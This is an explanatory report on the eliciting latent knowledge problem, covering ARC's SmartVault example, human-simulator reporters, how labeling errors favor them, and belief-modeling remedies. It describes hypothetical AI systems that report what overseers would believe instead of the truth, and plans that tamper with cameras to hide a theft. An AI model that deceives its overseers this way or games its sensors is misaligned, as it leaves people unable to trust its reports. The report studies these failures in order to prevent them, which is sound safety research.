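# Reporters that simulate better-informed humans in eliciting latent knowledge

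## The vault, the predictor and the reporter that imitates its labelers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world when the people who train it cannot check its answers. Knowledge is "latent" when it is part of the system's internal model of the world but does not show in the outputs that people see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its name and standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In it, they consider the simplest training method one might try and describe a model that answers each question the way its human labelers would. This model would do perfectly in training and still give false answers where people most need true ones. ARC called it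 the human simulator, and Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, still introduce ELK by contrasting a human simulator with an honest "direct translator".

An obvious fix is to get the labels from people who think harder, know more or have help. ARC tried several such fixes on paper and each time found a harder case, built on the simple one, in which the reporter imitates the improved labelers instead.

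### A diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera, other sensors, and many actuators, the mechanisms by which it acts. The right combination of actuators can stop very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through the camera but cannot work the actuators well enough, so an AI system works them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera will record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate those judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video scores well.

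This design is attractive because it works without anyone having to understand the actions. But that also means a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal and a plan that lets the robber leave with it both score well, as long as the camera still shows the diamond in place. Christiano told a version of this story earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. In that version, the AI's plan changes some configuration files, opening a security hole that no human evaluator can recognize, and sends a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

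More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on them, partly because a capable enough planner might defeat all the sensors together, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own control system is already in a bad position. They would rather use the predictor's internal state. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, then the hack must be represented somewhere in its computation. So they add a second output to the model, the reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If it answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", that is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody ever learns how the theft would have worked.

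The reporter needs training data, and people can label only the cases where they are sure what happened. ARC's baseline method therefore lets a weak AI run the vault, so that human labelers can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may attempt tampering, but only of a kind that any labeler would spot. Training rewards the reporter for matching the labelers' answers, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already computed what is happening, and putting that into words may well be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

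### Two reporters with the same training loss

To find out what else the training might produce, ARC assumes that the predictor and the labelers each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another might be the voltage on some wire. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing probable values for the rest. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, and infers everything else, including the second part of the video. A labeler sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers the rest using a different net, the human one.

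The direct translator is the reporter that ARC wants. It converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the human's variables. Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. It then answers from the human variables, as a person would. The answer expresses what the predictor has inferred in words people can use, but it may be false because the predictor may be wrong.

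The naive human simulator passes much less information to the human net. It feeds in only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, then computes what an ordinary labeler would conclude from them. ARC contrasts what the human should believe with what the human would believe after seeing that video and those actions.

A precursor to the report, Christiano's post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the difference in symbols. Let s′ be a state of affairs in the AI's model and O′(s′) the observations it gives rise to. Let s be a state in the human's model, O(s) the observations that follow from it, and P the human's probabilities. The honest route applies a map c directly to the AI's state, giving c(s′). The other route is

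c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

which is the probability the human would give to each state s after seeing the observations that s′ produces. The AI's state enters c\* only through O′(s′), so any two states with the same observations must get the same answer. The post's example is a cat. In one state a cat is really in the room, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map c keeps the two apart. The map c\* sends both to "there is a cat in the room".

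The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that look identical on the predicted video, one with the diamond on its pedestal and one without it. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

In training, the two reporters give the same answer to every question, because the labelers can follow every case and correctly conclude what happened. The reporters therefore have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), so the labels don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model step by step to reduce the loss, toward either one. Any preference must come from something else, such as which reporter is smaller or faster to run. This assumes perfect labels. If the labelers make even one mistake, the simulator reproduces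 it and has a lower loss than the other reporter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same point without vaults or Bayes nets in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

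### Builder, breaker and the worst case

ARC conducts this research as a game between two roles. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the humans might work that could make the strategy fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or impossible. The builder needs a new strategy if the story holds up, and otherwise the breaker needs a new story. The first strategy, training on easy questions, fails in a test case with two mismatched Bayes nets, where the bad reporter is the naive human simulator.

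ARC rejects a strategy if it could plausibly fail in even one way, however unlikely that failure is in practice. It does so mainly because it fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. In *My research methodology*, Christiano also argues that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in general, so work on paper can move fast. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that meets this standard at 25 to 50 percent, and the ARC report gives his estimate for ELK as perhaps 50 percent. In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies and reported that every strategy ARC had thought of so far had a counterexample.

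Christiano and colleagues grant that real neural networks do not run tidy inference in a single Bayes net, but say this does not matter for their purpose. A predictor that did so is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy claimed to work for any predictor has to work for this one, and they see no reason why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. That seems right for a worst-case standard, but a counterexample under that standard shows only that the training method fails to rule out the human simulator. How often gradient descent would in fact arrive at it is a separate, empirical question.

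The breaker cannot win with just any wrong answer, either. ARC asks for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough, for example, that it can predict what people would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases involving the same words.
- The answer is plainly wrong, about something concrete that people can grasp. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original is a clear case. A thief who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, and ARC sets such puzzles aside.
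- The model knows that the answer is wrong.

The last condition is the most important and the hardest to define. ARC has no formal definition of what a model knows, but an appendix to the report offers informal signs. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and the model's predictions should be better because that feature tracks it. A predictor that correctly forecasts a normal-looking video because its net represents a convincing fake on the pedestal clearly shows both signs. If its reporter then answers that the diamond is safe, that answer counts as a failure. If the predictor had instead represented the fake as the real diamond, the same false answer would not count as a failure, because there would be no knowledge to elicit.

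### What the simulated judge has to go on

Every bad reporter in this family computes what some person or group, called the simulated judge, would conclude. For the naive human simulator, the judge is an ordinary labeler. A better-informed simulator replaces the labeler with a person who thinks for longer, a person who has learned more science, or a group with AI assistants. Every judge sees the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part, but not the rest of the predictor's internal state.

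A judge in this position can go wrong because they lack evidence. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with Neptune, which is too faint for the naked eye. Astronomers had worked out roughly where it must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them observed it until Johann Galle turned a telescope on it in September 1846. That observation gave Galle evidence his colleagues lacked. The judge can lack evidence in the vault example too. In an appendix, ARC describes a predictor that first draws a compact description of one possible future and then renders a video from it. Two such descriptions could follow from the same actions and render to the same video, with the diamond on the pedestal in one and in the robber's bag in the other. The reporter reads the description, but the judge gets only the video and the actions, so more education or time to think would not help the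 judge determine where the diamond is.

The judge may also have the evidence but lack the knowledge to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams camera images and LiDAR data (distance measurements made with laser pulses) to a human operator. The AI receives the same data, but the LiDAR points are meaningless to the human, so the AI may know far better how large and how far away the surrounding objects are. Similarly, in the vault, someone who knows the relevant engineering may be able to tell with certainty from the list of actions that the camera will fail.

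Finally, a judge may have the evidence and the knowledge and still not finish the reasoning. Friedl and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, as a lack of mathematical skill or computing power, but leave it out of their analysis. ARC takes it seriously and gives encryption as an extreme example. If one person encrypts a text, an equally clever person who sees only the encrypted version would need an exponentially long time to work out what it says. Milder cases are common, since a labeler with ten minutes will not consider everything that a labeler with ten weeks would.

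The three causes have different remedies. More time helps with unfinished reasoning, and education or expert advice helps with missing knowledge. The remedy for missing evidence is another sensor or a reporter that reads the predictor's state directly.

### Four test attacks

We can compare simulated judges using four ways of stealing the diamond. In each, the diamond leaves the vault and the predictor's net represents the theft, but the camera still shows a diamond.

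1. *The screen.* A robber walks into view and stands a screen in front of the camera, painted with the diamond on its pedestal. The video shows the screen going up.
2. *The software flaw.* The plan exploits one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, any of which a human could think of after looking for it.
3. *The memory attack.* The plan corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, by way of a fact about transistors. The physics behind it is unknown to people, but they could learn it.
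4. *The alien regularity.* The plan exploits a pattern that only the predictor's model represents. Imagine thousands of actuator timings and small temperature changes that together freeze the camera's picture, where the reason they do so has no usable statement in terms of wires, heat or code.

The hundred flaws and the transistors are ARC's examples, but this report adds the stipulation that the physics is learnable. The screen is adapted from ARC's example of a robber who puts up a fake screen, which later rips and reveals the theft. The alien regularity is this report's illustration, based on ARC's argument that gradient descent may find some kinds of knowledge with less computation than any process resembling human science. People might come to understand even this pattern if they had unlimited time or help. But ARC wants a competitive method, meaning one that needs only a little more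 computation than training the same AI without it, and it supposes that this budget runs out before people understand the pattern.

The naive human simulator reports that somebody has blocked the camera with the screen, because any labeler who watches the video will say so and the training data contain many examples of tampering this crude.

It usually does badly against the software flaw. ARC imagines a person who plans the attack, thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds the plan around flaw 9. An equally able observer reviews the same actions, thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. If every flaw is equally likely to come to mind, an observer who checks three of the hundred will find the right one 3 percent of the time. The observer could have understood the plan if someone had explained it.

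Going through all hundred flaws would not help with the memory attack, because the labeler's net has no variable for the physics involved. The actions look innocuous and the video looks normal, so the simulator answers that the diamond is safe, as it does for the alien regularity.

If a careful labeler declined to answer whenever the actions were beyond understanding, a reporter that simulated that labeler would express doubt about every complicated plan. This would not help anyone choose between plans, because the good ones are beyond understanding too, which is why the owner built the system. In the Alignment Research Center's version of the breaker's case, the labeler may also have no reason to doubt, because some tampering looks entirely unsuspicious to the human net. Afterwards, there may be no further action that would reveal the tampering, because the camera and actuators are by then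 connected only to a convincing simulation.

These errors are also systematic. The search procedure looks for plans that score well, and with the naive simulator it rejects the screen attack but will usually let the other three through. It may even favor them. As Christiano observes in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, corrupted sensors can show a vault more secure than any real one could be, so a search for the safest-looking future may predictably lead to a hacked camera.

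## A reporter that copies one labeler's mistakes

The direct translator and the naive human simulator do equally well in training only while every label is correct. Suppose one of the vault's labelers can't see the pedestal in low light and habitually answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there. In a few of her dim videos, the diamond is gone. The direct translator answers "no" for those videos because the predictor's state represents an empty pedestal, and training counts each "no" as an error. A reporter that computes what this labeler would say answers "yes" and matches every label.

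The reporter now simulates one particular person, including that person's lapses, which makes it even less useful than the naive simulator. If a plan dims the lights before the robber puts up his screen, the naive simulator would catch the screen, but this reporter answers that the diamond is safe. The search procedure may well find such a plan.

### What a wrong label costs an honest reporter

We can roughly quantify this. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, or 0.1 percent, are wrong. Score each reporter by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label the human chose. If the translator gives each wrong label a probability of 1 percent, it loses −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, per wrong label and about 46 nats in total on the ten. (Nats are the units of log loss for natural logarithms. In bits, the units for base 2, the total is about 66.) A reporter that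 predicts all ten errors with near certainty loses almost nothing on them. Assume both reporters do equally well on the other 9,990 labels.

Suppose also that training picks the reporter with the smallest sum of loss and description length, where description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies the reporter. Real training only loosely resembles this, but the assumption lets us measure both quantities in bits. Training then picks the error-copying reporter if its description is less than 66 bits longer than the translator's. If its description is shorter than the translator's, training would pick it even without labeling errors, and the errors only add to its advantage.

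Sixty-six bits is about eight characters of plain text, which is very little if the reporter has to include its own model of how a person judges a video. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a good predictor already needs a model of human behavior, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. In that case, the extra bits only have to specify where to find the model in the predictor and whatever is peculiar to this labeler.

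The allowance also grows with the data. At the same error rate, a million labels include 1,000 wrong ones, which add about 6,600 bits to the translator's penalty. The description of the labeler stays the same length, so with enough data any fixed pattern of error becomes worth copying.

Copying the labeler's mistakes saves bits only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If the ten wrong labels were random slips, a reporter could reproduce them only by storing which ten of the 10,000 they were. That takes about 111 bits, more than the 66 it would save. ARC is therefore concerned with systematic errors, which a short rule such as "she answers yes when the room is dim" can predict.

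ARC does not know how low the error rate would have to be, but uses one in a billion as an example. At that rate, a set of 10,000 labels has a 99.999 percent chance of containing no errors, and the translator's expected loss from errors is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A set of a billion labels would have one error on average. If the translator gives the wrong label a 1 percent chance, it loses 6.6 bits, so the copier is favored only if it needs at most six extra bits. A translator that gives the wrong label a one-in-a-billion chance would lose about 30 bits to the same error.

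### Separate habits for separate labelers

Hiring more labelers may not help, because the reporter can learn each one's habits. Suppose a second labeler sees well in dim light but mistakes any flicker in the picture for a theft. Each person labels half the data and makes five mistakes. The reporter's input may reveal who wrote a label, for example through the wording of the question or the kind of case each person tends to get. If so, the reporter can apply each labeler's habit to that labeler's cases. It still saves all 66 bits, though it now has to describe two people.

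The copier saves fewer bits if nothing identifies the labeler. Suppose ten dim cases and ten flickering ones trigger a habit, and each labeler gets half of each kind. Ten of these twenty labels are still wrong, but the reporter cannot tell which. Its best option is to give even odds, which loses one bit per case, or 20 bits in total. The translator loses about 66, so the copier's lead shrinks to 46. The copier's answers also do less harm, since even odds on a dim video would at least make the owner look again.

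A majority vote is more accurate than a single labeler if the labelers' mistakes are independent. When three people label every case and each is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, two or more are wrong in about three cases per million. But the vote doesn't correct mistakes that they all share, and people who have had the same training and watch the same video will share many.

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would collect data from different people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely careful data. They would also train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This is sensible, but it fails if the plan fools every reporter.

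### Pointing at a strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument before ARC did. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he describes an AI that must put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it the concept of a strawberry, one person, User1, places objects on the pedestal, and another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The label is therefore the end of a causal chain that runs from a strawberry farm through the strawberry on the pedestal to User2's perception, her judgment and her finger on the button.

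The trainers want to point at the strawberry, which is in the middle of the chain, but the concept that best predicts the labels comes later. If User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, neither the facts about strawberries nor User2's idea of a strawberry explains the label, but a concept such as "whatever makes somebody press the button" does. That concept also covers all the ordinary cases, because a real strawberry usually leads to a button press. Concepts from late in the chain reflect earlier events as well as later accidents that concepts from early in the chain miss.

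An AI that had learned the late concept could satisfy it with a convincing plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that presses the button. Yudkowsky adds that this problem may appear late in development. An AI that knows little about psychology cannot use a model of User2, so it may learn a good strawberry concept at first and lose it once it understands User2 well enough.

He considers several remedies. The AI could stay as close as possible to the training examples, even buying the same brand of strawberry at the same supermarket. It could also ask which concept the trainers meant, but it would have to describe the alternatives rather than test them, because an experiment always favors the late concept. For example, if the AI makes a plastic strawberry to see whether it counts, User2 presses the button.

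The trainers could also forbid the strawberry concept from passing through the AI's model of User2. Yudkowsky worries that the forbidden model could reappear as some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that happens to track what User2 would fall for. He still thinks machine learning might be able to handle this, for example by capping how complicated the strawberry concept may become after the AI has learned it well. On Arbital, he also suggests a toy experiment in which simulated labelers make regular mistakes and the AI has some way to press the button itself.

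### Why ARC puts data errors second

Christiano and colleagues accept the argument, but data errors "take a back seat" in their work. They see many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, but are less hopeful about inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training choose one reporter over another when both fit the labels equally well. Even with flawless labels, inductive bias alone can make training choose the naive simulator, so the training method needs to change anyway. Until it does, we may not know what kind of data it will need, or what would make that data flawless.

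They also expect a good method to have some margin for error, so that if training favors the translator when the labels are perfect, it still does when the labels are very slightly imperfect. In the units used above, if the translator had a 200-bit advantage, training would still favor it over the copier when up to 30 labels were wrong.

Yudkowsky put more weight on the errors, since he expected the best possible classifier, in the limit of advanced intelligence, always to pass through User2. ARC sees this as a different guess about which part of the problem to attack first. Which guess is right seems to depend on how the number of wrong labels grows with the data set. An advantage of a fixed number of bits can offset only a fixed number of wrong labels, however large the data set. ARC's order of work therefore makes sense if the reporter can learn from few labels, or if error rates can fall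 as the data set grows. If the error rate stays the same as the data set grows, no fixed advantage is enough, and Yudkowsky's conclusion follows.

### ARC's remedies

If training rewards the reporter for exactly reproducing the human's answer, a reporter that models the labeler has an advantage even in matching arbitrary word choices. As one remedy, ARC would generate a second answer to the same question and have the human compare the two. The reporter's answer would get a loss of 1 if the human finds it unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. Honest answers should then almost never incur a loss.

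Few predictions are unambiguously worse than others. If the diamond stays in the room, giving that outcome a 10 percent chance rather than 90 percent wasn't clearly a mistake. ARC avoids this problem by having the predictor sample one definite future and the reporter answer questions about it, so there are no probabilities to compare. This handles quibbles and matters of taste, but not the labeler in the dim room, who is confident that "yes" is the better answer.

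To reduce the mistakes people make confidently, ARC would train an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong. The human can then decline to judge often, as long as enough cases remain in which people are confident and almost never wrong. ARC expects the critic's job to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and the human's judgment. But a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to talk people into doubting anything, and a critic may not mention a mistake it has detected. ARC would address this by training critics with the help of AI systems that are already trustworthy, so this remedy depends on AI help in judging answers.

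Another approach is to learn from less data. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, ARC can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The 0.1 percent in the worked example is ten times that. But the obvious way to learn faster is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, which contains a ready-made model of people. ARC rules out this shortcut and expects to work hard to prevent it. It also suspects that the reporter will need a lot of data in the cases that matter most, where an honest translation is complicated compared with the predictor.

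Finally, because labeling every example with extreme care would cost too much, ARC would look for the few labels that cause the problem. Trainers would start with questions on which the simulator and the translator disagree, then use influence functions, which estimate from the gradients how much each training example affects the model's answer to a given question. They could discard the most influential examples or relabel them more carefully.

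This would work well if only a handful of bad labels kept training from favoring a translator. It is less promising when the mistake is common. If the labeler has answered "yes" to hundreds of dim videos, no single label stands out, and removing one changes little. Rechecking a label also helps only if the person doing it can see what was missed the first time.

If the remedies removed every wrong label, the 66 bits would fall to zero and the error-copying reporter would lose its advantage. The naive human simulator would still fit the labels exactly as well as the translator, so the outcome would again depend on inductive bias. The screen would no longer get past the reporter, even in the dark, but the software flaw, the memory attack and the alien regularity still would, because even a labeler who made no mistakes in training would see nothing wrong with those plans.

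### Using a model of the labeler to correct her

Trainers could also use a model of the labeler to interpret her ratings. If they knew what she believed had happened, they could treat her rating as a judgment of that instead of what did happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) formalizes this idea. It starts from an experiment that Amodei, Christiano and Ray described in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Anyone who knew that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could conclude that they liked grasping, and reward that.

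The trainers have to know something about the labeler's errors in advance, because they can't infer them from her behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for people's actions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The observed behavior is p(R). For any behavior and any R, some planner would produce that behavior from R. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose.

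Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. If −p is the planner that does with a reward function R what p does with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same behavior as p applied to R, and the pair takes barely any more code to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior. They conclude that we need assumptions about people that no amount of observation can supply. The same ambiguity applies to labels, which are also behavior. When the labeler answers "yes" about a dim room, she may be misjudging where the diamond is or correctly answering a different question, such as whether anything looks disturbed.

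Lang and Forré therefore assume a good deal about the human from the start. They suppose that she cares about a list of features, and they use two maps. For a course of events ξ, the feature map λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present. For an observation o, the belief map ε(o) lists how strongly she believes each one to be present. A third list, R, contains the value she puts on each feature. The true score of the events and her rating of the observation are then

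G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R  and  G_O(o) = ε(o) · R,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The trainers know both maps and her ratings, and want R, which would give them the true score of anything.

Write the belief lists as the rows of a matrix E and the feature lists as the rows of a matrix Λ. The ratings reveal only the product E R. If some other list of values R′ satisfies E R′ = 0, adding it to R changes none of her ratings, so no feedback can rule it out. What remains ambiguous about the true scores is therefore

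Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where ker E is the set of all such R′ and V is the set of value lists that the trainers consider possible. The ambiguity vanishes when every undetectable change in V also leaves the true scores unchanged. It is enough for this that every feature list λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of belief lists ε(o). In practice, any feature that can occur must be one that she sometimes believes she sees.

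In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates computer code and misses a vulnerability. In a simplified version with two features and made-up numbers, the labeler values working code at 1 and a vulnerability at −5, but the trainers don't know that yet.

| Code | Really present (vulnerability, works) | Labeler believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Block B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −4 |

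Let v be the value of a vulnerability and w the value of working code. Block A alone gives the equation 0·v + 1·w = 1, so w is 1 and v could be anything. The trainers might settle on v = 3 and reward the AI for writing insecure code. Block B adds v + w = −4, which gives v = −5. The matrix E now has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the zero list satisfies E R′ = 0, so no other values of v and w fit the ratings. The true score of block A is (1, 1) · (−5, 1) = −4, but the labeler gave it a 1 because she never found its vulnerability. Her mistaken rating is still in the data, where it does no harm because the trainers know what she missed.

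Prior knowledge can sometimes replace data. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that vary in four features, and the trainers can learn what she likes from her ratings of four well-chosen stories. They need only three if they already know that a child's liking for scary stories is always the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

### What the trainers must already know

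The code example works only because somebody could fill in the table. The trainers need the list of features, what the labeler believes about each observation, and any limits on her values, and they rely on her ratings being a simple weighted sum. They also need the column that records what is really present. To write (1, 1) for block A, somebody has to know about a vulnerability that the labeler missed. In the vault, somebody would have to know that the diamond is gone when the video shows it in place, and the direct translator was supposed to provide that knowledge.

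Nobody can write these maps down exactly, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute that "covers" the true model of the human, meaning that it can express every combination of true scores and ratings that the true model can. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if it leaves none, it gives the right scores without anyone having to know the true model. The substitute also has to be easier to specify than the true scores. A model with the single feature "goodness" can represent one person's true scores and ratings, but anyone who could fill in its feature map would already know the true scores.

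Their candidate is a large neural network. Its internal state when it reads the full course of events serves as λ, on the assumption that a linear map (a fixed set of weighted sums) could turn that state into human features. The map has to exist, but nobody needs to find it. A second version of the network, adapted to believe what the human believes, serves as ε. Trainers use the adapted network to fit a linear probe, a single weighted sum over the internal state, to the human's ratings. They then apply the probe to the original network to score what really happened, so the adapted network is needed only during training.

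Lang and Forré acknowledge that building the adapted network is the most speculative step. If the human lacks only evidence, trainers can use the same network and show it only what the human saw. If the human also lacks knowledge, trainers might instruct the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. An instruction may change what the network writes without changing what it represents. Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, found that a probe trained on a model's internal activations can sometimes tell true statements from false ones even when the model's output is false. An earlier version might not have the same blind spots as a person.

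Without any such adaptation, the method is close to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from human ratings to score an AI's behavior. Lang and Forré show that the learned score is then G_O, the value of what the human believed, which makes the model a naive human simulator that gives a score instead of an answer.

The simulator can come back even if the adaptation succeeds. Suppose the network's internal state contains two numbers, t and h. The number t is 1 if the diamond is missing, and h is 1 if an ordinary viewer would think it missing. While the network has the beliefs of an ordinary viewer, t and h always agree, so its state is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a probe that reads t fits the ratings as well as a probe that reads h. But the original network's state during the memory attack is (1, 0), so when the probes are moved to that network, the probe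 on t gives the plan a bad score and the probe on h gives it a good one.

Lang and Forré's condition fails because (1, 0) is not a weighted sum of (0, 0) and (1, 1). The remaining ambiguity is between honest translation and simulation. To resolve it, the trainers would need ratings from someone whose own beliefs are (1, 0), who knows that the diamond is gone and that an ordinary viewer would not notice.

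## A reporter that simulates a human who thought for longer

Whoever arranged the theft would know both things. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a training method in which a trusted human works the vault's actuators by hand, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then labels the result. The operator and the observers all see both parts of the video and the list of actions, but the operator also knows what the actions were for.

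### Labels from the person who planned the trick

The operator doesn't have to be cleverer than the observers. He watches the first part of the video, looks for an idea that would produce the effect he wants, and chooses actions to carry it out. An observer has to work backward from the actions to the idea, which is usually harder. The operator therefore has unusually accurate values for the few variables in the Bayes net that his idea involves, but knows no more than anyone else about the rest.

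The test attack that uses a software flaw is a trick of this kind. The operator knows that he used flaw 9 of the hundred, so when asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, he writes "no". The observer, who thought only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, would have written "yes".

The direct translator also answers "no" if the predictor has detected the flaw. The naive human simulator answers "yes", so training now penalizes it. As a rough illustration, suppose that in 500 of 10,000 training cases an operator steals the diamond using one flaw picked at random from the hundred, and that the simulated observer always checks three. She finds the flaw in about 15 cases and misses it in 485. If she estimates about a 1 percent chance of tampering whenever her checks find nothing, the simulator loses about 6.7 bits on each miss and about 3,400 bits over the whole data set. This is about fifty times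 the translator's loss from its mistakes in the dim room.

The simulator could reduce this loss by hedging. About 5 percent of the plans that look clean to the observer are tricks, and a reporter that gave every such plan a 5 percent chance of tampering would lose about 2,800 bits, the least possible with a fixed probability. To reduce the loss further, the reporter has to work out which plans are the tricks.

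Trainers can also use many operators. ARC assumes for simplicity that all humans share one Bayes net, but where people understand different things, each would label the cases they understand. The data would then include a hardware engineer's tricks as well as a programmer's. An operator may occasionally devise a trick that fools the predictor too. The translator would then answer wrongly and training would penalize it, but it would still avoid the losses that come from ignoring what the predictor knows.

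### An observer who checks all hundred

The operator's trick still relies only on ideas that the observer could have had herself, so the breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an observer with much more time. This reporter takes the same inputs as the naive simulator and uses the same human net, but it searches for explanations far more thoroughly than a person would. Its search covers all hundred flaws and finds that the actions exploit flaw 9, so it answers "no", as the operator did.

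Taken to the limit, this would be perfect inference in the human net. Christiano had already described that limit in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where he defines how an idealized human answers a question q after making observations ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability of each state s given the observations, computed without error. Answer turns those probabilities into words, for example that a cat was in the room until recently but has probably just left. Real people make mistakes and run out of time, so they only approximate this. The idealized human has neither problem, but still can't infer anything missing from the human's own model of the world, because the states s all come from that model.

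Perfect inference is also infeasible. Running a Bayes net forward is easy, since one can start with the variables that depend on nothing and pick a value for each of the others in turn. Running it backward means finding what best explains the observations, and the number of candidate explanations can grow exponentially. If the text in ARC's encryption example had a 128-bit key, trying every key at a rate of a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years.

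The breaker therefore settles for a reporter that does its best inference in the human net, given the predicted video. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough to fit the training data. Suppose the operator hacks the camera and then removes the diamond. A predictor that missed the hack would forecast a video of the diamond leaving, so one that correctly forecasts an uneventful video must have identified the flaw. If the predictor can find a flaw that a human also thought of, a good enough search of the human net should find it too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the translator also gets the answer wrong. Both reporters could also fail to decode an encrypted message. The translator does no better in any of these cases, so the training data no longer favors it.

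This argument is plausible but incomplete, because the predictor may have found the flaw by a shortcut that the human net lacks. The reporter might then have to search much longer than the predictor did. ARC acknowledges that the argument skips some subtleties about how much computation inference takes. The predicted video does make the search easier, because an uneventful video of a vault with a robber inside suggests that something needs explaining.

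According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the human simulator is one example of a reporter that learns to reason on its own instead of looking at the predictor. Such a reporter learns its reasoning from human-level questions, so its ability won't extend to harder ones. The best-effort reporter fits this description well. More thinking time improves its reasoning, but it still ignores most of the predictor's internal state.

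### Clean checks and false confidence

The best-effort reporter catches the software flaw, which the naive simulator usually misses. It still misses the memory attack and the alien regularity because it uses the same human net, which has no variables for either. No operator could have planned these attacks, so the training data contain no examples of them.

The naive simulator gives the same false answer to the memory attack, but with slightly less confidence. For illustration, suppose the simulated human starts out believing that 1 percent of plans tamper with the camera, and spreads that 1 percent evenly over a hundred known methods. Suppose also that a check always finds a method if the plan uses it and never raises a false alarm. After k clean checks, the probability of tampering is

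0.01(1 − k/100) / [0.01(1 − k/100) + 0.99].

This probability is 0.0097/0.9997, or about 0.97 percent, with three clean checks and zero with a hundred. The table lists these probabilities alongside the number of tricks the same simulated human would miss in the training set described above.

| Methods checked | Operators' tricks missed, out of 500 | Probability of tampering after clean checks |
|---|---|---|
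| 3 | 485 | 0.97% |
| 50 | 250 | 0.50% |
| 90 | 50 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

Training favors the thorough human because she misses fewer tricks. But during the memory attack every check comes up clean, and each one makes her more certain that nobody has tampered with the camera. Her reasoning is sound, and her certainty would be justified if the hundred methods were the only ones.

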